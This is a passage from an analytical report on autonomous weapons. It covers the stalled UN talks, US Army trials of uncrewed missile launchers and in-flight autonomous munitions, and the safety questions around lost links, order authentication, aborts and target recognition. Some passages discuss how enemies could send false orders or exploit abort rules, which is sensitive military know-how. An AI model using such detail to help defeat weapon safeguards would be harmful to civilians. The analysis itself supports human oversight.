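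Russia opposes binding rules and has long maintained that existing law is enough. China's position is harder to classify. Its delegation told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it proposed a definition that few real weapons would meet. The weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to extend its own abilities by learning, so the ban would not cover a missile with an abort command.

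The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a final report with elements for a possible set of rules but did not settle whether the rules should be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). A review conference met from 16 November to decide what to do with those elements.

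About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, and that negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words. They agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument". The experts will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker.

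Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because the states had never before agreed to draft an instrument, but any of them can still block it in 2028. Some observers and former military officers therefore want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention. Campaigners took that route to the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. Both came into force, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them.

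In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans in the United States and China should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and by China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. If this were a commitment, it would go beyond Directive 3000.09, which lets a weapon choose its own target once a person has activated it.

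## Field trials of uncrewed launchers

The US Army has been developing an uncrewed launcher since February 2020. It could field the launcher without the senior review as long as the launcher can't select its own targets. Wherever the Army has described how its prototypes fired, a soldier gave the command remotely and the software mainly drove the truck.

### How soldiers drive and fire an empty truck

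The Army's Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (AML) began as a HIMARS. *Army developing new iterations of autonomous missile launcher* (Skelley, 2025) quotes Lucas Hunter, who led the project at the Army's Aviation & Missile Center, calling HIMARS "100% manual". The fire mission arrives digitally, but one soldier drives the truck and a gunner works switches, buttons and a keyboard to fire. In 2020 the Army's long-range fires planners asked whether soldiers could do both jobs remotely, and Congress added money for a demonstration. The engineers had to return the HIMARS in its original state, so they fitted the robotics without drilling or welding.

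Soldiers can move the AML in three ways. They can drive it by remote control (teleoperation), set a series of points for the software to drive to in turn (waypoint navigation), or have it follow another vehicle, such as a crewed HIMARS (convoy mode). The launcher navigates with cameras, GPS and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, according to The War Zone's *Army’s New PRsM Ballistic Missile Hits Moving Ship For The First Time*.

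Driving cross-country is harder for software than driving on a road. Self-driving cars can follow painted lanes, but the AML must deal with what Hunter called "holes" and "cliffs" in *Testing of the Army's first autonomous vehicle speeds ahead* (Skelley, 2022). He also wanted sensors that emit no light or sound, so that the launcher would not "light up like a Christmas tree" in front of an enemy. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported that on 4 December 2024 it ran a modified HIMARS without a driver, by day and night, using such sensors.

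Soldiers fire the AML by sending it target data and a launch command, either remotely or through a control panel on its side. The Army wants a later launcher to reload itself as well. The last column of the table shows what the Army asked companies for in late 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Army issues RFIs for Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher program*.

| Step | Crewed HIMARS | AML prototypes | Planned successor |
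|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Headquarters | Headquarters | Headquarters |
| Driving | A soldier in the cab | Software, or a soldier by remote control | The same, with room for a driver if wanted |
| Turning to the firing direction | The driver | The launcher, on a soldier's instruction | The launcher, on instruction |
| Aiming and firing | A gunner in the cab | A gunner elsewhere | The launcher, on a command from outside |
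| Reloading | The crew | Soldiers | The launcher, with no human help |

### From Oklahoma to Palau

The Army first fired the AML on 16 June 2021 at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. Soldiers from a HIMARS unit acted out a 75-minute mission across three imaginary Pacific islands, with enemy ships and air defences as the targets, according to Army Times' *US Army fires autonomous launcher in Pacific-focused demo* (2021). They fired seven rockets, most of which stood in for longer-range missiles. The AML and a crewed HIMARS fired the seven between them, Sterenfeld (2021) reports in *Army holds live-fire test of robot missile launcher*. Soldiers in the HIMARS aimed and fired the AML's rockets remotely. Tolson (2021), in *Soldier touchpoints guide successful autonomous launcher demo*, gives the total without mentioning the second launcher, so a reader could easily credit the AML with all seven.

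Hunter described a modest aim for this trial, which was to show that soldiers could drive a vehicle of that size remotely, line it up and fire it, and they did. The project had cost about $10 million by then. Tolson adds that the trial revealed "physical and cybersecurity challenges" for uncrewed launchers, but doesn't specify them.

By April 2024 the engineers had built a version without a cab. *Army uses human-machine integration to boost mass fires* (Southerland, 2024) reports that soldiers from the Tennessee National Guard fired six practice rockets from it over about two weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the last three in quick succession on 24 April. The launcher drove from a hiding place to a firing point, turned to the direction it had received, and fired when a gunner at a remote position gave the command. The soldiers were on the loop during the driving, which Skelley (2024)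 calls "supervised autonomy" in *Autonomous Multi-domain Launcher meets another program milestone*, and in the loop for the firing.

The practice rocket has no warhead or guidance system and flies only about 10 miles (16 kilometres), according to The War Zone's *Our First Look At The Army’s Unmanned HIMARS Launcher Truck Firing*. It is cheap and suits a small range, but firing it can't show whether the launcher correctly passes on the target data that a guided missile needs before launch.

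Two months later, on 16 June 2024, the Army used the AML to fire two guided missiles, called Precision Strike Missiles, from Palau, an island country in the western Pacific, during Exercise Valiant Shield. The launcher was at Palau's international airport, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. *3d MDTF demonstrates ability to operate in the Indo-Pacific* (Page, 2024) reports that the Army had never used the launcher or the missile outside the United States before. The exercise was also more realistic than the Yuma trial because the headquarters were far from the launcher, with an operations centre in Hawaii and a battalion command in Japan.

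Page writes that the AML "was able to engage a moving maritime target", the decommissioned USS *Cleveland*. A moving target would be unusual because the Navy normally uses stationary hulks, as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Army Launched New Ballistic Missile at Navy's Last SINKEX Target* points out. The War Zone suggests that another vessel may have been towing the ship. The ordinary PrSM can hit only fixed targets, so the Army may have fired an early version of the missile with a seeker. Marine fighter jets also took part in the attack, and Page does not report where the Army's missiles landed.

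Brigadier General Jeffrey VanAntwerp, head of operations for US Army Pacific, told Defense One that the Army "couldn't have asked for better results" (*Army tests next-gen long-range fires capability in Pacific*, 2024). He also listed what the launcher can do, including following waypoints and working by remote control, but he did not say which of these capabilities soldiers used that day. The Palau test is therefore good evidence that an uncrewed launcher can fire the Army's newest ballistic missile, but it leaves largely unclear how autonomously the launcher can do so.

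### DeepFires and the trials since 2025

In March 2025 the Army took the AML to Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert, for the Project Convergence experiment, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army showcases advanced Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (AMDL) at Project Convergence-Capstone 5* (2025). Raytheon brought a rival launcher, DeepStrike, which followed a crewed vehicle and fired three times, according to Breaking Defense's *Raytheon team demos new DeepStrike autonomous launcher at Army experiment* (2025). It fired a new training rocket that Raytheon hoped to sell to the Army. RTX (2025), Raytheon's parent company, credits Forterra with the self-driving technology and Oshkosh Defense with the truck.

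The Army may also have fired the AML in June 2025, but the only evidence is a photo caption in the U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026). The caption gives no place or number of rounds, and credits the picture to Sergeant Grayson Cavaliere. On 8 and 9 June 2025, Cavaliere was at Camp Shelby, Mississippi, photographing the same Tennessee battalion that had operated the AML in Palau. The captions in *1-181st Field Artillery Regiment fires HIMARS* (Cavaliere, 2025) describe routine annual training with HIMARS. The Army's press office may have mislabelled one of those pictures.

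In a more ambitious trial at Fort Irwin in July 2026, a small crew in one vehicle directed two uncrewed trucks, one a launcher called DeepFires and the other carrying more ammunition. Captain Lydia Laga reports on DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the machines took over the launching and the heavy work of resupply, while tactical decisions remained "entirely in the hands of the crew". The crew's vehicle can stay kilometres from the launcher, so an enemy who finds and hits the launcher doesn't hit the soldiers.

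Laga does not report whether DeepFires fired any rounds or describe what it does when it loses contact with the crew. She quotes Staff Sergeant Baylee Hopper, a section chief, who said that in future soldiers would do the job "from a computer screen". Hopper thought the exercise would help soldiers work out their role, which suggests that the Army had not yet settled it.

### The Marines, the sea and other countries

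The U.S. Marine Corps is ahead of the Army in that its uncrewed launcher is already in production. The launcher, ROGUE-Fires, is a four-wheeled vehicle that Marines operate remotely. One version fires the Naval Strike Missile, an anti-ship cruise missile, and by 2024 the Marines also had a version for the Tomahawk. Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* reports that Forterra supplies the vehicle's self-driving system. Forterra also works on DeepStrike and DeepFires. If the three systems share code, a fault in it could affect both services.

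Uncrewed ships can also carry launchers. In September 2021 the Pentagon published a video of *Ranger*, an experimental uncrewed vessel, firing an SM-6 from a launcher on its deck. Ukraine has used uncrewed launchers in combat, on a smaller scale. Its military intelligence agency said that a sea drone shot down a Russian helicopter with a missile in December 2024. That was short-range air defence. To hit a ship or a bunker hundreds of kilometres away, the drone would need targeting data from external sensors.

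Ukraine has operated launchers for the American Patriot air-defence system by remote control, according to The War Zone's *Autonomous Launchers Make Impact As Army Requirements Grow*. Such a launcher can operate from one spot, so soldiers can keep their distance without self-driving software. Australia is joining the United States in developing a smaller uncrewed launcher, which they hope to fire in Australia in 2027.

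### One crew and 48 rockets

Hunter said the point of the AML is to give soldiers more rockets to fire before they have to reload. A HIMARS carries six and an AML adds 12, so soldiers with one of each have 18, three times as many as with a HIMARS alone. This seems to be the "three-times increase in fire power" in the Army's articles.

Laga writes that one command vehicle will eventually control up to four launchers. If each carries 12 rockets, like the AML, one crew would control 48, eight times as many as a HIMARS crew. With Precision Strike Missiles, which come two to a pod, the crew would control 16, compared with two for a HIMARS crew. DeepFires may carry less, since Raytheon has not published full figures for it. With one pod of six on each launcher, the crew would have 24 rockets. The War Zone reports that one operator could control as many as six DeepFires vehicles, which would carry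 72 rockets at 12 each. These totals exclude the reloads on the resupply trucks.

Major Abner Gonzalez, the executive officer of the battalion that tested DeepFires, said it allowed "much more mass from a single Battalion with the same number of Soldiers", which would appeal to commanders. An enemy would have more trucks to find, and hitting one would kill nobody, which could also affect how governments act in a crisis. But Gonzalez said only that section chiefs could "theoretically" supervise several launchers. In July the crew had only one launcher and one resupply truck, so the trial could not show how they would cope with four.

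### Safety with nobody in the cab

Removing the three-person crew from a launcher's cab keeps those soldiers out of danger, but engineers then have to find other ways to catch problems the crew might have noticed.

A launcher may lose contact with its operators because an enemy jams the radio, a hill blocks the signal or an antenna breaks. If this happens while it is driving, it could stop, carry on to the next waypoint or return to the last place where it had a signal. Stopping is safest for anyone nearby, but it leaves a loaded launcher in the open. If it loses contact while preparing to fire, the cautious rule is to hold fire.

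Directive 3000.09 prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting new targets when its communications fail, but allows it to attack a target that an operator selected earlier. If a general approves a strike at 12:30, the link fails at 12:31, and the launcher reaches its firing point at 12:50, it could fire without breaking the rule, even though the target may have left and nobody can cancel the order. An expiry time on each order would limit this danger. Requiring a fresh command at the moment of launch would remove it, but an enemy could then prevent a launch by jamming the link.

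The developers give the launcher several ways to communicate. Laga describes a "multi-layered" network for the command vehicle, and Raytheon says that DeepFires can use different networks, including satellites. This should make lost links rarer, but it also gives an enemy more channels through which to try to send a false order.

A HIMARS gunner can radio back to question a strange order, but an uncrewed launcher needs technical checks instead. A cryptographic signature can show that an authorised person sent the order and that nobody altered it on the way, and a time stamp lets the launcher reject a copy of an old order. The army could also require two people to approve each launch separately. None of these checks catches an honest mistake, because an order with the wrong coordinates is still genuine if an authorised gunner typed them. A stored map of areas where the launcher may not aim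 would catch some of these errors. The control panel on the AML's side also needs a lock, since anyone can reach it when the launcher is unguarded.

The moving truck and the rocket exhaust both endanger people nearby. Hunter worried about putting a 36,000-pound (16-tonne) vehicle "in an area where there will be humans running around". Sensors can stop the truck when someone is in its way, and a speed limit makes a collision less likely. Before a launch, a soldier can check the surroundings through cameras or from a safe place with a clear view. A siren and flashing lights would help, but they would reveal the launcher's position. The army can fence off the area during peacetime training, but it may not be able to do so on an inhabited island during a war.

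If a rocket fails to leave its tube, it may still ignite later, so soldiers keep away from it for a time. An uncrewed launcher is safer than a HIMARS when this happens because nobody is sitting in it. But its software has to detect the failure, stop the rest of the salvo and report the problem, and somebody eventually has to go and deal with the rocket.

Automatic reloading adds moving machinery and very heavy loads. The Army told companies that the weight of some payloads would shift as they were raised to fire, which could unbalance a truck on a slope. Interlocks, which block one action during another, can prevent the launcher from firing while it is loading or driving.

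The launcher also has to identify which missiles it has just loaded. The Army wants the AML's successor to fire both strike missiles and interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. An interceptor may have to launch within seconds, so an army might let software fire it automatically under supervision. That permission must not carry over when the launcher is reloaded with strike missiles such as Tomahawks.

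Uncrewed launchers could be captured because developers want to hide them far from other troops. Scott Sanders of Forterra told reporters that a fleet of uncrewed vehicles hidden in the Pacific would be nearly as frightening as a B-21 bomber. A thief or enemy patrol that found one would gain live missiles, software and perhaps the secret keys that authenticate orders. The launcher can erase its keys if someone opens a protected panel, and its operators can disable it remotely if they still have a link. Guards would be more dependable, but they would reduce the number of soldiers that uncrewed launchers free up.

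Finally, a crew that supervises several launchers has to divide its attention between them. If each launcher needs a soldier's attention 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of four launchers need it at any given moment is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5 per cent. With six launchers it is about 11 per cent. The chance would probably be higher in battle, because a jammer or an incoming attack would cause trouble for several launchers at once.

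The crew's checks also become outdated. If a soldier takes a minute to inspect the ground around each of four launchers, the first inspection is three minutes old when the last one ends, and someone may have walked behind the first truck. An army could limit the number of launchers per crew, allow only one to fire at a time, or assign driving and firing to different people. It could also use software to flag the launcher that seems to need attention, but the crew may then stop watching the others.

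### What the trials have not tested

The cabless AML has eight launches on the public record, six at Yuma and two in Palau, and the Army presents all of them as successes. Only the two missiles fired in Palau were weapons the Army would use in a war. Eight successes are limited evidence of reliability, because a launcher that failed once in every four attempts would still complete eight in a row about 10 per cent of the time (0.75⁸). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, the Army would need 59 launches without a failure.

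The published accounts don't describe anyone jamming the link between the soldiers and the launcher. Laga writes that the DeepFires network "ensures" an uninterrupted flow of commands under electronic attack, but she gives no test result to support that. An army that buys these launchers for a war with China has to expect jamming, and a trial with working radios can't show how the launchers would perform under it.

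The terrain and weather were also mostly favorable. After the 2025 firings, Raytheon's Brian Burton said that his team still had to prove the launcher in a "complex battlefield", with fog, rain and burning vehicles. Engineers were often present too. At Fort Sill, only soldiers operated the system, while the people who had built it watched and cheered.

Most of what outsiders know about these trials comes from people with an interest in their success. Skelley and Tolson work in public affairs for the Army centre that developed the AML, Laga's article celebrates the brigade that tried DeepFires, and the information on DeepStrike comes from Raytheon. These sources are probably right about dates and the number of rockets, since mistakes there would be embarrassing. They have much less reason to report how often a soldier had to take over the driving, how often the link dropped, or whether a remote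 crew was slower than an ordinary one, though this information would be more useful to a buyer than more launch photographs.

### The Army's next launcher

In 2025 the Army moved the AML to an office that turns prototypes into programmes and renamed it the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (CAML). The Army now has a different launcher for nearly every missile and wants at most three types. In August 2026 it chose the Georgia Tech Research Institute to integrate CAML's vehicles and missile pallets, which other suppliers will build, and to lead the tests of whether the combined system works. The agreement is worth up to $33.4 million over about 36 months. The Army says it has not yet decided to produce CAML.

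The medium version of CAML comes first. On 14 October 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano said that the Army had chosen a supplier for the platform and might announce the award within 30 days, according to Defense Daily's *Official*. The Army had been aiming to award CAML contracts by the end of August, according to Shephard Media's *US Army’s future autonomous launcher nears next phase*. Part of the difficulty was that companies had proposed heavier vehicles than the Army wanted. Lozano decided that 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) was too much and set a limit of 36,000 pounds. He wants the medium CAML to carry Tomahawks and Patriot interceptors as well as the rockets that HIMARS fires.

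Shephard Media's *US Army seeks CAML-Lite autonomous launcher prototypes for 2027 live-fire trials* reports that the light version, CAML-Lite, should offer the same three driving modes as the AML and resupply itself with "minimal human intervention". The Army hopes to sign the first agreements on 18 December 2026 and to fire prototypes in mid-2027 at Talisman Sabre, a joint exercise in Australia. The Vanguard's *Army targets CAML-Lite live fire at Talisman Sabre 2027* (2026) reports that the companies must pay part of the cost and that no soldiers will operate the launchers at the exercise. The firing will therefore provide little evidence of how a tired crew would manage them, although the Army may buy further prototypes for soldiers in Hawaii to try. A heavy version, possibly for Dark Eagle, is due in 2028 or 2029.

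This timetable is hard to reconcile with the Army's goal of fielding autonomous fires by fiscal 2028, which its acting secretary, Adam Telle, set in a memo signed on 1 October 2026. Defense Daily's *Army To Establish New Command, Acquisition Office For Autonomous Systems* reports that the memo also creates a new command and a new buying office for autonomous systems. Fiscal 2028 ends in September 2028, but Georgia Tech's 36 months run until about August 2029. The Army could meet its goal with a simpler launcher or a handful of prototypes, but if it means CAML, soldiers may receive the launcher before the integrator has finished testing it.

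Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a similar push across all the services. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that on 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". Each service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth described may need a new law.

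A small Pentagon office is preparing the plan in the meantime and will coordinate spending on uncrewed systems. The National Law Review expects a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The same organisation would then be responsible for both finding a launcher's faults and getting it to the troops quickly. The robotic-systems command in the Senate committee's draft would also have its own authority over operational tests, although the draft assigns the Pentagon's separate testing office to check autonomous weapons.

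## Field trials of munitions that act on their own after launch

A munition may fly for minutes or hours after launch. In that time the target can drive away, and people can arrive who were not there when an officer approved the attack. Engineers are building munitions that respond in flight to such changes, and armed forces have started to test them on ranges and in exercises.

### How far a target can move

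For a moving target, the basic relation is:

distance the target can move = target speed × (decision delay + flight time)

Suppose that the decision delay, the time from the last sighting of the target to the launch, is zero and that the target is a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour. A missile that averages 1 kilometre a second takes 500 seconds to fly 500 kilometres, and the vehicle can cover about 4 kilometres in that time. A propeller-driven munition at an assumed 150 kilometres an hour takes an hour and 56 minutes to fly 290 kilometres, and the vehicle can cover 58 kilometres in that time. If the vehicle can head in any direction, it will be somewhere in a circle of about 55 square kilometres when the missile arrives, or about 10,600 square kilometres when the propeller-driven munition does. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas.

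If the staff take ten minutes to decide, the vehicle gains another 5 kilometres in either case. That more than doubles the distance for the fast missile but only raises it from 58 to 63 kilometres for the slow munition. Software that speeds up approval in a headquarters is therefore much more useful with a fast missile. With a slow munition, most of the uncertainty builds up after launch, so a person or a machine has to keep making decisions during the flight.

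Some drones stay up much longer. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone that destroys itself on impact, can fly for up to six hours, according to Army Recognition. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could move 180 kilometres in that time.

The information behind the approval also gets older when the target doesn't move. The general who approved the strike on the valley had an estimate of who was in the farmhouse. That estimate is about eight minutes old when the fast missile hits. It is nearly two hours old when the slow munition hits, and a family could have come home by then.

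### Three ways to find the target again

One remedy is to keep watching the target and send the munition new coordinates. A person still chooses the target and can reconsider with each update, for example if a bus pulls up. But a sensor has to stay on the target for the whole flight, and the enemy will try to jam the link. A seeker can cover short gaps in the updates. If it can search a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre and the vehicle moves at 30 kilometres an hour, it can still find the vehicle when the last reported position is up to two minutes old.

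The seeker can also recognise the target when the munition arrives. The seeker on the second version of PrSM combines several kinds of sensing to hit what Lockheed Martin calls "relocating or fleeting targets" (Fletcher, 2026, *Lockheed tests upgraded Precision Strike Missile designed to strike ships*). Lockheed Martin says that in a second flight test in August 2026, the missile opened its protective covers in flight and engaged its target (Ozberk, 2026, *Lockheed Martin Wins $1.2B PrSM Increment 2 Contract Following Second Maritime Test*). The Army has already signed a production contract, and the military expects the work to finish by mid-September 2031 (Lawrence, 2026, *Army inks $1.2B contract with Lockheed for Precision Strike Missile*). Lockheed will build the first missiles while flight tests continue in 2027.

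LRASM, an anti-ship missile that American aircraft carry, also uses its own sensor to locate ships. Defence Industry Europe reports that this makes it less dependent on reconnaissance aircraft, data links and GPS. With such missiles, a person picks the ship before launch, but software makes the final identification without an analyst checking it.

The third remedy is to give the munition authority to search an area. A Swedish demonstration in early 2026 was a nearly pure example. It used a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before it attacks, from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the startup Scaleout Systems. After someone pressed a button to start the mission, the drone surveyed the area for about 200 seconds, located and ranked the objects it detected, put an armoured engineering vehicle first, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less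 than 320 seconds and didn't need a radio link, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026). A pilot stood by to take over. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) points out that people had set the limits of the mission, including the map it relied on.

| Remedy | What a person decides | What the munition's software decides | What it depends on |
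|---|---|---|---|
| Updates from outside | Which target to attack, with a chance to reconsider at each update | How to fly there | A sensor on the target and a working link |
| A seeker that recognises the target | Which target to attack, before launch | Which object in view is that target | Good recognition and few similar objects nearby |
| Authority to search | The type of target, the area and the period | Which object to attack | Good recognition and limits that hold |

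A single weapon might follow updates for most of its flight, use its seeker at the end, and search for a target only if the updates stop. Jamming the updates could then cause the weapon, rather than a person, to select the target.

### Five munitions in Morocco

The US Army tested several Long Range Precision Munitions (LRPMs) together at Tan-Tan, Morocco, in May 2026, during the multinational exercise African Lion. The LRPM, an armed version of Anduril's Altius drone, has a range of over 290 kilometres and can be launched from a tube on the ground or from an aircraft. Two LRPMs struck simultaneously on 2 May and three did so on 4 May, according to the U.S. Army (2026). One operator controlled several munitions in flight. The Army describes the LRPM as "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)".

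The Multiple Simultaneous Engagement Technologies (MSET) software lets one soldier plan a mission, carry it out and monitor several missiles from an Android app, according to Skelley (2026), in *Army program aims to defeat multiple battlefield threats simultaneously*. It combines a program that finds and tracks targets in images with autonomy software from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

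An earlier version shows why simultaneous strikes tend to move the person from in the loop to on the loop. *Survive and project indirect fires* (Hudson and Haataja, 2018), by two Army writers, describes a project that ended with a flight demonstration in Utah in November 2017. It aimed to have one operator control six missiles against four stationary and two moving targets. The operator could fly all the missiles at once but had to carry out the final attacks one after another. If each attack took 20 seconds, the last missile would hit 100 seconds after the first, and by then the surviving vehicles would probably have scattered.

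The engineers' solution was to have the operator identify each target, then watch the software finish the attack, with the option to abort. They also hoped to increase the number of missiles from six to as many as 20. "Optionally human-on-the-loop" probably refers to this supervised arrangement, but the Army did not report which setting the operator used in Morocco, whether the targets moved, or whether anyone tried to abort an attack.

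The Army's account also overstates the soldiers' part. It credits an "operational Army user" with employing the five munitions, but *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026) reports that programme staff launched them and handed them to soldiers for the final phase. These were only the fifth to ninth test launches of the LRPM. The trial is good evidence that one trained person can supervise two or three of the munitions at the end of a flight with engineers at hand. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because the five munitions made only two coordinated attacks.

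In an Army demonstration at Fort Irwin in July 2026, two drones with infrared sensors found and reported a threat, and an LRPM struck it. In a separate demonstration, a crewed aircraft launched an LRPM that "independently identified" its target and destroyed it, according to *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026). That phrase could mean that the munition recognised a vehicle a person had already picked, or that it picked the vehicle itself. Ballew doesn't specify which, though under Directive 3000.09 the difference could determine whether the weapon needs senior review. Before the event, an Army manager told Roaten that apart from the pilot, only contractors and programme staff would carry out the firing, because the technology was new and risky. The Army plans to begin fielding the LRPM by the end of 2027.

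The U.S. Army is also buying other long-range drones. In March 2026 it picked three companies, AEVEX, Griffon and Dragoon, to supply a first set of long-range "launched effects", its term for drones that troops launch from aircraft or vehicles, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects* (2026). Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* that the Army also wants units in the Pacific and Europe to launch LUCAS drones at targets such as warships and ballistic missiles.

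Shield AI (2026) announced that one operator would use its Hivemind software to command a swarm of LUCAS drones in a demonstration that autumn. The company said that people would keep control of strike decisions, and also that Hivemind lets drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". These statements are consistent if the second refers only to flying, and a buyer should ask whether it does. In Defense Daily's *Shield AI's AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*, a Pentagon official more cautiously called the work an "initial step to integrate and assess" the software. No result was public by early December.

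### How munitions share out targets

The US Air Force had tested cooperating bombs five years earlier, in its Golden Horde programme. On 15 December 2020 an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs linked by radio. They detected a GPS jammer but, using priorities loaded by a mission planner, selected two more important targets instead. An incorrect software load then prevented the new target locations from reaching the bombs' navigation systems, and both bombs hit a "failsafe" location, the Air Force Research Laboratory reported (AFRL, 2021). Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called the test only a partial success.

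The next two tests went better. In February 2021, four bombs found a target that appeared during the mission, divided several targets among themselves and struck at the same time, according to AFRL. In May, the Air Force dropped six bombs. A ground station sent them a new high-priority target in flight, and two of them coordinated their arrival at a single location, according to AFRL (2021). Aerotech News reports that the bombs struck each planned target.

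Golden Horde's software worked with "plays", predefined behaviours that a group of weapons may use when certain conditions hold. AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they could use only plays that people had approved. Under Directive 3000.09, however, a weapon that chose its own targets would be autonomous even if it used only approved plays.

Munitions that divide targets among themselves generally exchange their positions and detections. If each runs the same calculation on the same data, they all reach the same allocation. Suppose munition A is 10 kilometres from one launcher and 12 from another, while munition B is 11 kilometres from the first and 20 from the second. If A takes the nearer launcher, B has to fly 20 kilometres, but if A takes the farther one, neither has to fly more than 12. The munitions can repeat the calculation when a new target appears or a munition is shot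 down.

An officer who approved both launchers as targets may not mind which munition hits which. But she should if the munitions carry different warheads and one launcher is near a farmhouse, because her estimate of civilian harm assumed a particular weapon. The planner then has to assign that weapon to that launcher before launch.

To arrive together, the other munitions take longer routes or circle until the slowest catches up. In a simultaneous strike, the first explosion doesn't warn the enemy of the rest, but the operator has to check every target at the same moment. With three munitions and ten seconds left, the operator has little more than three seconds for each picture. An Army briefing published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, lists "minimized operator workload" as a benefit of MSET, but a lower workload does not necessarily give the operator enough time to check each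 target.

### Limits that people can set before launch

The simplest limit is a boundary on a map, outside which the munition may not attack. A smaller area also contains fewer things to mistake for the target. Suppose that recognition software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for the target, and that there is one lorry for every 10 square kilometres. The fast missile's circle of 55 square kilometres contains five or six lorries, so the chance of a false match is about 0.5 per cent. The slow munition's circle contains about 1,060, and if the same software examined all of them, the chance would be about 65 per cent. A boundary works only if the munition can determine its position, so it needs a way to navigate when an enemy jams GPS, or a rule to break off when its position is uncertain.

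A time limit keeps the permission to attack within the period for which staff estimated civilian harm. A road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of commuters at seven. If a munition can loiter for hours, its permission to attack should usually expire well before it runs out of fuel.

Officers can also restrict the attack to a class of target, such as mobile missile launchers. The restriction works only as well as the munition can recognise that class, and some differences that matter in law are hard to see from above. Armies build ambulances on the same hulls as troop carriers, and a launcher looks much the same when its crew is trying to surrender. A planner can require higher confidence, or agreement between two kinds of sensor, but the munition will then reject more real targets.

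The operator may be able to abort an attack after launch. Hudson and Haataja describe an Army missile that sends back live video, so that the operator can call off the attack and redirect the missile. A munition flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres a second. If the operator needs ten seconds to notice a person, decide and send the order, the munition must be more than 420 metres away when that person comes into view. At 1 kilometre a second, the distance is 10 kilometres. A slower munition allows more time for the situation to change after the attack is approved, but it is much easier to stop near the end of its flight.

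An aborted munition still has to land somewhere, and it may not have the fuel to return from 290 kilometres away. The two Golden Horde bombs had a failsafe location. Over a populated country, someone would have to choose such a place before launch and make sure it stayed empty.

### What can go wrong in the air

A munition may attack the wrong object because something else looks like the target, or because the enemy has put out a decoy. Misidentifying an object can also cause an error in its estimated position. Tom's Hardware describes a method that estimates distance with a single camera by comparing an object's size in the picture with its known real size. If the software mistakes a lorry 3 metres high for an armoured vehicle 2 metres high, it will place the lorry at two-thirds of its true distance.

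Better target recognition doesn't protect civilians who approach a missile launcher after a strike is approved, because the launcher is still the right target. Engineers could train the software to detect people and abort the attack if it finds any, but an enemy who learned of this rule could protect launchers by parking them in crowds. The software would also have to distinguish civilians from the launcher's crew. Someone therefore has to watch the area and be able to intervene.

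The abort order may also fail to arrive, either because of jamming or because the Earth's curvature blocks direct radio at long range. A munition 290 kilometres from an antenna on a 10-metre mast has to fly at about 4,500 metres to stay in contact. If it flies at 100 metres, it loses contact about 54 kilometres away. Without a relay aircraft or a satellite, a munition that dives at a distant target loses its link just when the operator is most likely to see a reason to stop it. The munition can acknowledge each order so that the operator knows whether it got through.

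Designers have to decide whether the munition goes ahead or holds off when it receives no signal, as they do for an uncrewed launcher that loses its link. "On the loop" normally means that it goes ahead, so the operator can abort only if the link is working.

Two munitions may also hit one target by mistake. If they lose contact, each may calculate that the other has gone elsewhere, and both may select the most important launcher. Another launcher then survives, and the site receives twice the explosive the staff allowed for. If the second munition arrives ten minutes late, it may hit people who have come to help the wounded. Commanders sometimes want two munitions on a target, as the Air Force did in its last Golden Horde test, so software can't simply forbid it. The software needs a record of how many the officer approved, and it should be more cautious when the munitions lose contact.

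### What a range with known targets can't reveal

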